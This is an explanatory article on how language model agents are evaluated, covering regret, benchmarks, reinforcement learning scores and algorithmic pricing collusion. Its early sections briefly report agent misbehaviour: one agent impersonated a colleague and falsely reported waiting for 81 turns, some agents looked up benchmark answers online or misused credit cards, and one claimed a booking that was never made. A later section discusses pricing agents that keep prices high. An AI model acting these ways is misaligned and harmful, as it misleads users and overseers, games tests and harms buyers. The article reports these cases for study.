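# How the interactive behaviour of language model agents is evaluated: regret, task benchmarks, reinforcement learning scores and human judgement

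## What an evaluation of interactive behaviour has to measure

A language model agent is a computer system in which a large language model chooses actions and receives the result of each one before choosing the next. Companies use such agents to repair software, answer customers and book travel. To evaluate an agent, testers run it on a task and score or judge what it did, mainly in one of four ways. They can compute the agent's regret, which is its loss compared with an alternative it could have followed. They can also count the tasks it completes on a benchmark, add up the reward it collects in a reinforcement learning environment, or ask people to judge its behaviour. These methods often give conflicting results for the same run.

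### The agent loop

The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an agent in that field as simply a function from observations to actions. Each action changes the state of the environment, which gives the agent a new observation to act on.

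In a coding agent, the observation is text, such as a bug report, the contents of a file or the output of a test. The model writes text that includes an action, such as a command to edit a file. A program around the model runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model marks the job as finished or the program reaches a limit on time or steps.

That surrounding program, called the scaffold, supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. (Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, and call the part that runs the loop the "harness".) *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent runs from many benchmarks, defines an agent as a pair of model and scaffold. The pairing matters because the same model can score very differently with different scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's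 model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with a scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model had saved, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score after a similar change.

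The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets information from, including users and other agents. It has a state, such as the rows of a database, and the agent usually sees only part of that state. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its observations, actions and results in order. A claim in the trajectory may not match the final state. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the airline's database may not contain a reservation.

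A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick its next action based on what it has seen. Reward is a number that measures how good a step or a run was, and the return is the total reward from one run. Loss is reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A comparator is the alternative behaviour that testers measure the agent's result against. It can be another policy, a human player, or one fixed action repeated throughout.

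### What a score for single answers misses

Early tests of language models had one prompt, one response and one grade. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against using this format for safety tests. A questionnaire asks for one answer from predefined options, while an agent's actions change the environment and what the agent reads next.

One consequence is that errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task, then it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps $H_s$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

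$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The success rate falls to one half after about 69 steps with $p = 0.99$ and after about 693 steps with $p = 0.999$. The two models would score nearly the same on a test of single answers.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and having them look up one word per turn and keep a running sum. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of those answering without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on later turns dropped further when the experimenters put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. This effect was mostly absent in models that reason in text before they answer, so a constant error rate may be a better approximation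 for them.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Most of those reports would look reasonable in isolation. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the median failure originated 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

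A test of single answers also tends to include all the information the model needs. Users leave things out, and the agent has to notice and ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, the context or the constraints of each of 48 computer tasks either ambiguous or missing. With full information, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Across the six degraded versions, the success rate ranged from zero to 33.7%.

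When the constraints were missing, agents still finished the work in 77.5% of runs, but the result was zero because every finished run broke a rule that nobody had told the agent about. This scoring is arguably harsh, but agents could have asked for clarification. They did so in roughly a tenth of the degraded runs with three of the four scaffolds, and in about a quarter with the fourth. Huang and colleagues sent no reply to agents that asked, so an agent that sensibly stopped to wait for an answer left its task incomplete.

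In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) answered agents' questions through a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every original task. By the same measure, its success rate was 38.7% after the experimenters deleted two pieces of information, and 80.6% when it was also allowed to ask questions. The recovery is more informative than the drop, which is partly due to the choice of tasks: half of the altered tasks were picked because agents always failed them in trials. But each question interrupts somebody and delays the work. An evaluation that counts only successes ignores this, so it will favour an agent that asks about everything.

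An evaluation also has to account for partners who react. What an agent says changes what the user says next, so two agents given the same task soon have different conversations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, measured what happens when testers reuse the user's lines from a recorded conversation. They took scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each talking with its own simulated user, and gave the failing model the user's lines from the passing model's conversation. It then passed in 45.8% of cases. In the reverse swap, 54.2% of passes became failures. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed only 3.6% of verdicts, so the result of a replayed test depends a good deal on which model took part in the original conversation.

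Chen and colleagues also put all the facts from failed conversations into one prompt, and many of the failures disappeared. In one scenario, a beginner's stock-keeping spreadsheet grows, request by request, into a system fit for a large company, and the user then asks for a plan to build it within a couple of months. Models tend to give way gradually in such conversations, but are more likely to spot the mismatch when they see all the demands at once.

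The ranking of agents can depend on how long the conversation lasts. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had eleven coding agents fix bugs while a simulated developer responded to each attempt. After one turn, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had resolved 31.9% of the 72 tasks and GPT-6 Astra 12.5%. By the eighth turn, Claude Fable 5.1 had resolved 76.4% and GPT-6 Astra 81.9%. The final gap is only four tasks, too few to show which agent is better, but the disappearance of a 19-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

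### Four choices behind every evaluation

Every evaluation fixes an environment or partner, a score, a comparator, and a way of averaging runs. Published results often emphasise the score and make the other three hard to find.

Changing the partner an agent works with can raise one agent's score and lower another's. Wu and colleagues tested agents with two simulated developers. One always described the bug clearly and guessed its cause correctly, while the other's clarity varied as it does in real development sessions. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards early success, GPT-6 Astra fell from 0.656 with the ideal developer to 0.580 with the realistic one, while Kimi-K3 rose from 0.428 to 0.470.

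The scoring rule defines what counts as good behaviour, and that definition can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Agents can also score well while behaving badly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a comparison covering 21,730 runs, found in its logs agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and agents that misused credit cards while booking flights. A good outcome doesn't guarantee a satisfied user either. In tests with simulated users, *UXBench Pro* (2026) found almost no correlation across assistants (0.106) between how often they resolved the user's problem and how often the user gave up on them.

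ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. For the same agent behaviour, that percentage would have been the same or lower if the organisers had used the fastest tested human on each level as the comparator.

The way results from repeated runs are combined can change which agent scores higher. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent attempts at a task will succeed in three out of three only about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). In experiments by Huang and colleagues, agents on the Codex scaffold succeeded at least once in three runs more often than agents on the NullClaw scaffold (36.1% against 28.1%), but succeeded in all three runs less often (9.7% against 12.1%). On these figures, someone who can discard failed attempts should prefer Codex, while a business whose customers each get one attempt has more reason to care about consistency.

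### The four families of methods

Regret comes from the theory of repeated decisions. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight, and applies it to changing environments and to games against other players. Other kinds of regret compare the agent with a more demanding alternative than the best fixed decision.

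Task benchmarks test whether an agent completes a given task. Many compare the final state of a database or code repository with a required state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that a single check of this kind does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

Reinforcement learning environments, such as games and simulated businesses, give reward during the run or at its end, and the agent's result is its return, the total reward it collects. Developers also use the reward to train the model. A return has no natural scale, so testers often report it on a scale set by the returns of two reference policies.

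Human judgement includes ratings, votes between two agents, and what users do when they use an agent in their own work. It can capture tone, clarity and trust, which a database does not record. People are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model as the judge instead.

### Ten parcels

An invented example shows how the families differ. An agent must send ten parcels, one after another, and picks courier X or courier Y for each. A parcel that arrives on time earns a reward of 1 and a late one earns 0. The agent uses Y for the first four parcels, two of which arrive late, and X for the remaining six.

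| Behaviour | On time, parcels 1–4 | On time, parcels 5–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Always courier X | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Always courier Y | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The agent's return is 7 because it counts only the parcels that arrived on time. On a benchmark with a pass mark of eight, the agent fails, as would an agent that delivered every parcel late. That pass mark is right for a shop that has promised its customers eight on-time deliveries.

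The agent's regret against always using X is 9 − 7 = 2. It arose because the agent didn't know from the start which courier was better, and the table shows that all of it came from the first four parcels. If the agent stayed with X from then on, its regret would remain 2 however many parcels followed. Its regret against always using Y is −1, because it did better than it would have with Y alone.

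If always-Y counts as 0 and always-X as 1, the agent scores (7 − 6)/(9 − 6), or one third. This score places the agent between two known policies, and would change if the testers chose a different pair. The table doesn't show how customers would rate the agent. They may rate it well because it warned them about the delays and apologised, or badly because it was curt with the people whose parcels came on time.

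All of these numbers describe one run. Suppose the first agent delivers seven parcels on time in every run, while a second delivers nine in half its runs and five in the other half. Their average returns are equal, but only the second ever passes the benchmark, which it does in half its runs.

The two comparison rows also rest on the assumption that each courier would have been just as punctual whatever the agent chose. If courier X gives priority to regular customers, an agent that used X from the start might have had all ten parcels delivered on time, and the true loss of the agent being evaluated would then be 3.

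## What regret measures, and what low regret guarantees

The parcel agent had a regret of 2 against always using courier X and of −1 against always using courier Y. Every kind of regret is a subtraction of this sort, and the kinds differ in what the comparator may do. Giving the comparator more freedom cannot lower the agent's regret on the same run, and may raise it.

### Kinds of regret

Suppose an agent acts for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ it plays action $a_t$, and $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss that action $a$ brings in that round. External regret compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight:

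$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Dynamic regret uses a comparator that picks the best action afresh in every round:

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{a} \ell_t(a)$$

Swap regret uses a comparator that copies the agent but replaces each action with a substitute, and it must use the same substitute every time the agent plays that action. If $\phi$ is the rule that assigns the substitutes, then

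$$S_T = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(\phi(a_t))\bigr]$$

Swap regret is never negative, because $\phi$ can leave every action unchanged. External regret can be negative, since an agent that changes its action at the right moments can beat every fixed action.

The run below has six rounds and two actions.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
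| Loss of A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Loss of B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent plays | A | A | A | B | B | B | |
| Agent's loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The agent lost 4 and would have lost 3 by playing either action in every round, so its external regret is 1. It lost 2 over the three rounds where it played A and 2 over the three where it played B. In each set of three, the other action would have lost only 1. Playing B wherever it played A, and A wherever it played B, would therefore have reduced its loss by 2, which is its swap regret. The dynamic comparator has the zero-loss action in every round, so the dynamic regret is 4.

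Dynamic regret is often too strict. If a coin toss decides in each round which action loses a point, every agent loses about half a point per round while the comparator loses nothing, even though the agent has made no mistake. The measure makes more sense when losses drift slowly enough for an agent to follow them. Swap regret detects a narrower kind of mistake, one tied to the agent's own choices. In the table, the agent tended to play A when B was better and B when A was better, and external regret shows only half of the resulting loss.

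In a bandit problem the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. The simplest version gives each option $i$ a random reward with a fixed mean $\mu_i$. If $\mu^*$ is the highest mean and $N_i$ is the number of times the agent chooses option $i$, the expected regret is

$$\sum_i (\mu^* - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[N_i]$$

Suppose one option pays off 60% of the time and another 50%. An agent that chooses the worse option in 30 of 100 rounds on average has an expected regret of 30 × 0.1 = 3. This formula takes luck out of the score. Park and colleagues instead compute regret from the losses that actually occurred, and the two measures can differ for the same run. An agent that always chose the better option has zero expected regret, but it has positive regret on the realised rewards if the worse option happened to pay more over that run.

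### Why the standard is slow growth

An agent has to choose before it sees the losses, so it can't guarantee zero regret, but it can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is called sublinear regret and is written $R_T = o(T)$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If regret grows linearly, the agent keeps doing worse than a fixed action by the same average amount per round.

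A no-regret algorithm has to meet this standard for every possible sequence of losses. No finite run can establish that, so experimenters rely on statistical tests of the trend. The standard is also relative, so an agent can have zero regret and still deliver every parcel late if both couriers are always late.

Follow-the-leader, an obvious way to learn, plays whichever action has lost least so far. Park and colleagues describe a textbook sequence of losses on which it does badly. In round 1, action 1 loses 5 and action 2 loses nothing, so the rule picks action 2 for round 2. Action 2 then loses 10 and action 1 loses nothing, which leaves action 1 with the smaller total, 5 against 10. The rule switches to action 1 for round 3, when action 1 loses 10. The losses keep alternating, so the rule loses 10 in every round from round 2 onwards, while either fixed action loses 10 every other round.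 Regret therefore grows by about 5 per round.

An agent that spotted the alternation could beat that sequence. But an adversary that reacts can defeat any predictable agent by assigning a loss of 10 to the action the agent is about to play and 0 to the other. After $T$ rounds the agent has lost $10T$. The two actions' losses add up to $10T$, so the better action's total loss is at most $5T$, and the agent's regret is at least $5T$.

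Randomising helps because an adversary that knows the agent's probabilities still doesn't know which action the agent will draw. An agent that chooses evenly between the two actions loses 5 per round on average, wherever the adversary puts the loss. But always choosing evenly is not enough, because the adversary could put every loss on one action and none on the other. Standard no-regret algorithms therefore shift the odds gradually. Multiplicative weights gives each action a weight, multiplies it by $e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}$ after each round, and draws the next action with probabilities proportional to the weights. The constant $\eta$ is small, so no single round changes the odds much. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to the running totals before it picks the leader.

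### When every player has low regret

When several agents play the same game repeatedly, each agent's losses depend on what the others do. Low regret then has implications for the group's joint behaviour. If we pick one round at random from the record of a long game, the players' actions in that round follow a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions. Player $i$'s payoff is $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ when it plays $a_i$ and the others play $a_{-i}$.

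The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could gain on average by switching to one fixed action $b$ throughout:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_i(b, a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } b$$

It is a correlated equilibrium if no player could gain by any rule of substitution $\phi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and rule } \phi$$

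Economists often explain the difference with a mediator who draws a joint action from $\sigma$ and privately tells each player its part. In a correlated equilibrium, a player has no reason to disobey after hearing its instruction. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player has no reason to opt out before hearing its instruction, but it may then receive one it would rather ignore.

A player's external regret divided by $T$ is the most it could have gained per round by switching to a fixed action. If this average goes to zero for every player, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The same argument, with substitutions in place of fixed actions, shows that the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria if every player's average swap regret goes to zero. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026)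 states both results, which are decades old. They concern the average record of play, and behaviour from round to round may never settle. They also don't imply that the outcome is good for the players or for anyone else.

Low swap regret also protects an agent from manipulation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls an algorithm non-manipulable if an opponent can do no better in the long run by changing its strategy over time than by keeping one fixed strategy, which may be random. In two-player games, the no-regret algorithms with this property are exactly the ones with no swap regret. With several learners, an opponent may still gain by steering them as a group, even if each has no swap regret. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this, but the learners have to compute an equilibrium of a new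 game in every round, which is impractical in large games.

### Opponents who react

External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, just as the parcel table held the couriers' punctuality fixed. A real opponent might have moved differently.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. Two players each cooperate or defect. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

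| Agent's behaviour | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 20 | 0 |

An agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Its opponent cooperated once and then defected nine times. Against those ten moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so defection was the best fixed action and the external regret is zero. An agent that always cooperates earns 30, but its opponent cooperated in all ten rounds, and defecting against those moves would have earned 50. Its external regret is therefore 20, even though it earned more than twice as much as the agent that always defects.

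External regret favours defection because, whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to the agent's regret against always defecting. If an agent's external regret is sublinear, the share of rounds in which it cooperates must approach zero. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that when both players minimise external regret, their average play converges to mutual defection.

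Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, repairs the comparison by including the opponent's reaction. Let $u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ given everything the agent has played so far. Then

$$P_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a, \dots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

The comparator plays $a$ from the start and receives the payoffs that history would have produced. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating would have earned 30, and the agent earned 14 by always defecting, so its policy regret is 30 − 14 = 16. In the version of the parcel story where the courier gives priority to regular customers, the agent's policy regret is the loss of 3.

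*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible. In its construction, an agent earns 0.5 for repeating the action it played in both of the last two rounds, 1 for switching after playing the same action twice, and 0 whenever its last two actions differed. The best plan is to repeat one action forever. But external regret holds the past fixed, and with the past fixed, a switch in any given round would have earned 1, so the steady agent's external regret grows by 0.5 per round. Any agent that keeps its external regret sublinear in this environment earns almost nothing.

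The conflict disappears if the opponent uses a stable no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose choices barely change when the last few moves change. Arora and colleagues show that an agent with no external regret then has no policy regret either. Multiplicative weights is stable in this sense, but tit-for-tat isn't, because a single move reverses its behaviour. Two agents running multiplicative weights in the prisoner's dilemma would end up defecting almost all the time, but neither would have policy regret, because steady cooperation by one would not have led the other to cooperate.

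Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, if the opponent never forgives a defection, an agent that tries defecting once can never undo the damage. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of moves, the agent can repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory. This slows learning, but most of each block then shows how the opponent responds to that action alone.

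A fixed action is also a weak comparator. The best reply to tit-for-tat over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last, which earns 32 points, 2 more than the best fixed action. Policy regret in the form above doesn't count those 2 points. Liu and colleagues define a "repeated policy regret" whose comparator may itself react to the history and change over time. By this measure, two players who both use tit-for-tat have sublinear regret. Sublinear regret against this richer comparator is impossible in general, so the guarantees need limits on how much each strategy depends on the distant past and on how fast the comparator changes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends policy regret to games with a changing state that the agent sees only in part, which is closer to the situation of a language model agent.

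A tester can compute external regret from the record of one run if the record shows the loss from each unused action. To compute policy regret, the tester also needs to know how the opponent would have behaved if the agent had acted differently, which requires rerunning the opponent or building a model of it. Replaying a recorded user's lines to a new agent avoids this work, but relies on the assumption that the user would have said the same things to that agent.

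### Sellers who keep prices high

Two competing sellers are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Cooperation between them harms buyers, though, so a regulator wants algorithms that fail to cooperate.

Concern about this grew after a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They had two sellers set prices by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. The sellers usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and captured roughly 70% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. Later experiments found similar behaviour in commercial language models. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) ran multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader in the same kind of market for a million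 rounds, and prices went to the competitive level. They also proved that low external regret was not the reason.

Their proof uses a market with two identical sellers, zero costs and buyers who must buy from one of the two. Demand follows a logit curve, so a cheaper seller gets more of the buyers but not all of them. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 earns

$$\frac{p_1}{1 + e^{\,p_1 - p_2}}$$

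The competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1 per round. Nisan and Zerah show that for any price above 2, however high, there is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which neither seller ever charges less than that price. In most rounds both sellers charge the lower of two prices, and occasionally both charge the other, much higher price.

Prices of 3 and 30 satisfy the conditions of the proof. Both sellers charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the other. They split the buyers equally, so each earns an average of 30/11, or about 2.73 per round. The best single price a seller could switch to is about 26.75. At that price, the seller would win nearly all the buyers in the round when the rival charges 30 but almost none in the other ten, and would earn an average of about 2.34. Undercutting the price of 3 would earn only about 1.65. So neither seller has any external regret,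 although both earn nearly three times the competitive profit.

Swap regret detects the arrangement. A seller that kept its price of 3 but replaced 30 with 26.75 would earn about 25.75 instead of 15 in every eleventh round. Its total swap regret therefore grows linearly, by about 1 per round on average, for as long as the arrangement lasts.

This proves that such sellers exist, but it doesn't predict that ordinary algorithms will behave this way. One can build a no-regret seller that follows the script as long as its rival does and switches to multiplicative weights at the first departure, but it is harder to see how two sellers would arrive at the same script by accident. The result also assumes that buyers can't walk away, which is what lets prices rise without limit.

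The half of the result that guarantees near-competitive prices covers a wider class of markets, including those where buyers may decline to buy. It still assumes logit demand and two identical sellers, who must choose from a finite list of prices whose range includes the competitive price. If neighbouring prices on the list are at most $\epsilon$ apart and both sellers have no swap regret, then in the long run both charge within $2\epsilon$ of the competitive price in almost every round.

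The proof eliminates prices one at a time, starting with the highest. If that price is well above the competitive level, the next one down earns more whatever the rival charges, so both sellers learn to stop using the highest price. The same argument then applies to the highest remaining price, and a similar argument eliminates prices that are too low. The proof only requires each seller to stop playing actions that have almost always done worse than some alternative. Nisan and Zerah call such agents "domination-avoiding", and they include multiplicative weights and every algorithm with no swap regret.

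Q-learning falls outside the class because it takes future payoffs into account. A Q-learning seller can learn that undercutting today leads to a price war tomorrow, and so keep its price up even when a cut would raise its profit immediately. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since it also won't apply to other "sufficiently clever" agents. These may well include a language model that reasons about how its rival will react.

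Both sellers also have to meet the condition. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller uses a common type of no-regret algorithm and the other steers it towards high prices. Both charge more than the equilibrium price in a constant fraction of rounds and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. Both also have vanishing external regret, so a regulator who tested only external regret would clear them.

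### Auditing a seller's records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators test swap regret instead, which they call calibrated regret. They reason that a seller who responds as well as it can to the market, given its rivals' prices, isn't colluding. A seller that repeatedly passes up an obvious gain from changing its price either prices badly or is helping to keep prices high. Both kinds of seller would fail the test, which they consider acceptable because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

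They use swap regret partly because sellers may know things that the regulator doesn't. In one of their examples, a seller can recognise buyers who are unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival charges 0.66 throughout. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. The seller has no external regret, because no single price would earn it as much as its two prices do. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and swap regret includes that gain.

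Hartline and colleagues reject policy regret for this purpose. A seller with low policy regret may keep its price high because it expects a cut to provoke its rival, and they count that as collusion. So policy regret is the better measure for the prisoner's dilemma but the wrong one here, at least from the buyers' point of view. Regret measures how well an agent did for itself, so an evaluator who cares about other people has to choose the comparator with them in mind.

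For each round, the auditor needs the price the seller posted, the quantity it sold, and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose among the possible prices. The records don't show what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the auditor has to estimate it. If the algorithm chose price $p$ in round $t$ with probability $\pi_t(p)$ and the seller sold $x_t(p)$, the auditor enters $x_t(p)/\pi_t(p)$ for that price and zero for the others it could have chosen. Suppose a seller posts 0.60 in a tenth of rounds and sells 0.4 units each time. For that price, the auditor enters 4 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct 0.4.

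This method fails for prices that the algorithm never posts, so the 2024 version of the audit required sellers to give every price some probability. The 2025 version drops that requirement. For a price with zero probability, the auditor uses the estimate for the next lower price with a nonzero probability, or assumes the maximum demand of 1 if there is none. Demand doesn't rise with price, so this estimate errs towards a higher regret, which counts against the seller.

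The auditor then works out how much the seller would have gained by replacing each price $p$ with its best substitute $q$, for an assumed cost $c$ per unit:

$$\tilde{R}(c) = \sum_{p} \max_{q} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(p)\bigl[(q-c)\,\hat{x}_t(q) - (p-c)\,\hat{x}_t(p)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimated demand. Since the regulator doesn't know the true cost, the auditor calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest value. The seller passes if that value, plus a margin for statistical error, is below a set limit.

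With enough rounds, the audit is highly likely to pass sellers with low regret and fail those whose regret is high at every plausible cost. For 19 possible prices up to 0.95, all equally likely, with a regret threshold of 0.006 and 95% confidence, the formula in the paper gives roughly 70 billion rounds as sufficient. Fewer may be enough, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method best suits online markets with very frequent sales. The verdict also applies only to a single run, so a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to use a collusive algorithm passes if the toss selects the non-collusive one.

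Unknown costs are a harder problem because more data doesn't solve it. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 for a million rounds, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice an example limit of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was only about 0.003, so the seller passes the audit if the regulator considers that cost plausible.

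The seller gave its algorithm the correct cost, but the algorithm still set a price that would suit a competitor with higher costs. A regulator can detect this only by finding out the actual cost of production in that market. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

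## Experiments that score language models by regret

In a laboratory experiment, the tester sets the losses and so can compute the regret of every run exactly, whereas an auditor has to estimate what a seller would have earned at other prices. Since 2024, researchers have used such experiments to check whether language models learn from repeated decisions as well as standard no-regret algorithms do.

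### GPT-4 against the standard algorithms

Park and colleagues tested mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. They told the model that it faced a decision problem of 25 rounds and that an outside system set the rewards and might change them each round. They asked it to maximise its total reward, but didn't mention regret or suggest a method. In each round the model received the rewards of all actions in all earlier rounds and replied with a probability for each action. Its score for the round was the average reward under those probabilities. For example, if it gave probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to two actions with rewards of 1 and 2, it scored 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8.

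This is easier than most real tasks in that the model never had to explore. It learned what every action would have earned, including those it had given a low probability.

The model chose between two actions whose losses ranged from 0 to 10. In some runs, the experimenters drew each round's losses at random from a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution. In others, each action's loss followed a straight line or a sine wave over time.

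They compared the models with two algorithms. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) chooses the probabilities $\pi$ for the next round that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \langle \ell_i, \pi \rangle + R(\pi)$$

The sum is the loss $\pi$ would have incurred in the rounds so far, and $R$ is a penalty for lopsided probabilities. Without the penalty, this is follow-the-leader, but the entropy penalty that Park and colleagues used makes it multiplicative weights. If two actions have total losses of 12 and 10 and $\eta$ is 0.5, multiplicative weights picks the action with the lower loss with a probability of about 0.73. The other algorithm was follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL), which uses random noise instead of a penalty.

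According to the experimenters' tests, GPT-4's regret grew sublinearly in most cases and was sometimes lower than that of both FTRL and FTPL. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open models did worse. Beating FTRL and FTPL is less impressive when the losses follow a trend, because these algorithms are designed to limit regret on the worst possible sequence, not to exploit a predictable one. When the losses drifted gradually, GPT-4's dynamic regret over 25 rounds averaged 12.6, compared with 36.6 for a version of FTRL that restarts from time to time.

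The same procedure works for games, where the other players' choices determine what each action earns. Park and colleagues ran six classic two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, 20 times each. They also generated 50 games with three players and 50 with four, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 10. The models saw only what each of their own actions would have earned against the others' choices, never the payoff tables. Their regret again grew sublinearly in most games, was often lower than that of FTRL and FTPL, and was occasionally negative. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player keeps regret low by defecting, so low regret there does not indicate cooperation.

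Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict text can behave like a no-regret algorithm because of how some of its training text is structured. A document might list how often somebody clicked on each of three films and then name that person's favourite. The clicks are noisy evidence of what the person likes. A model that learns to predict the favourite will name each film with the probability that it is the favourite, given the clicks. Park and colleagues prove that, if the noise is Gaussian, such a model acts like FTPL. When they fitted this theory to GPT-4's choices, it reproduced GPT-4's regret well where that regret was low, but not where GPT-4 failed. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

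### Two tests for sublinear regret

Park and colleagues proposed two statistical tests for judging from a finite run whether regret is sublinear. The trend test counts how often the average regret per round falls from one round to the next. If falls are no more likely than rises, the probability of at least $s$ falls in $n$ steps is at most

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{n}} \sum_{k=s}^{n} \binom{n}{k}$$

For nine falls in ten steps this gives (10 + 1)/1024, or about 0.011, so chance alone would rarely produce such a steady decline.

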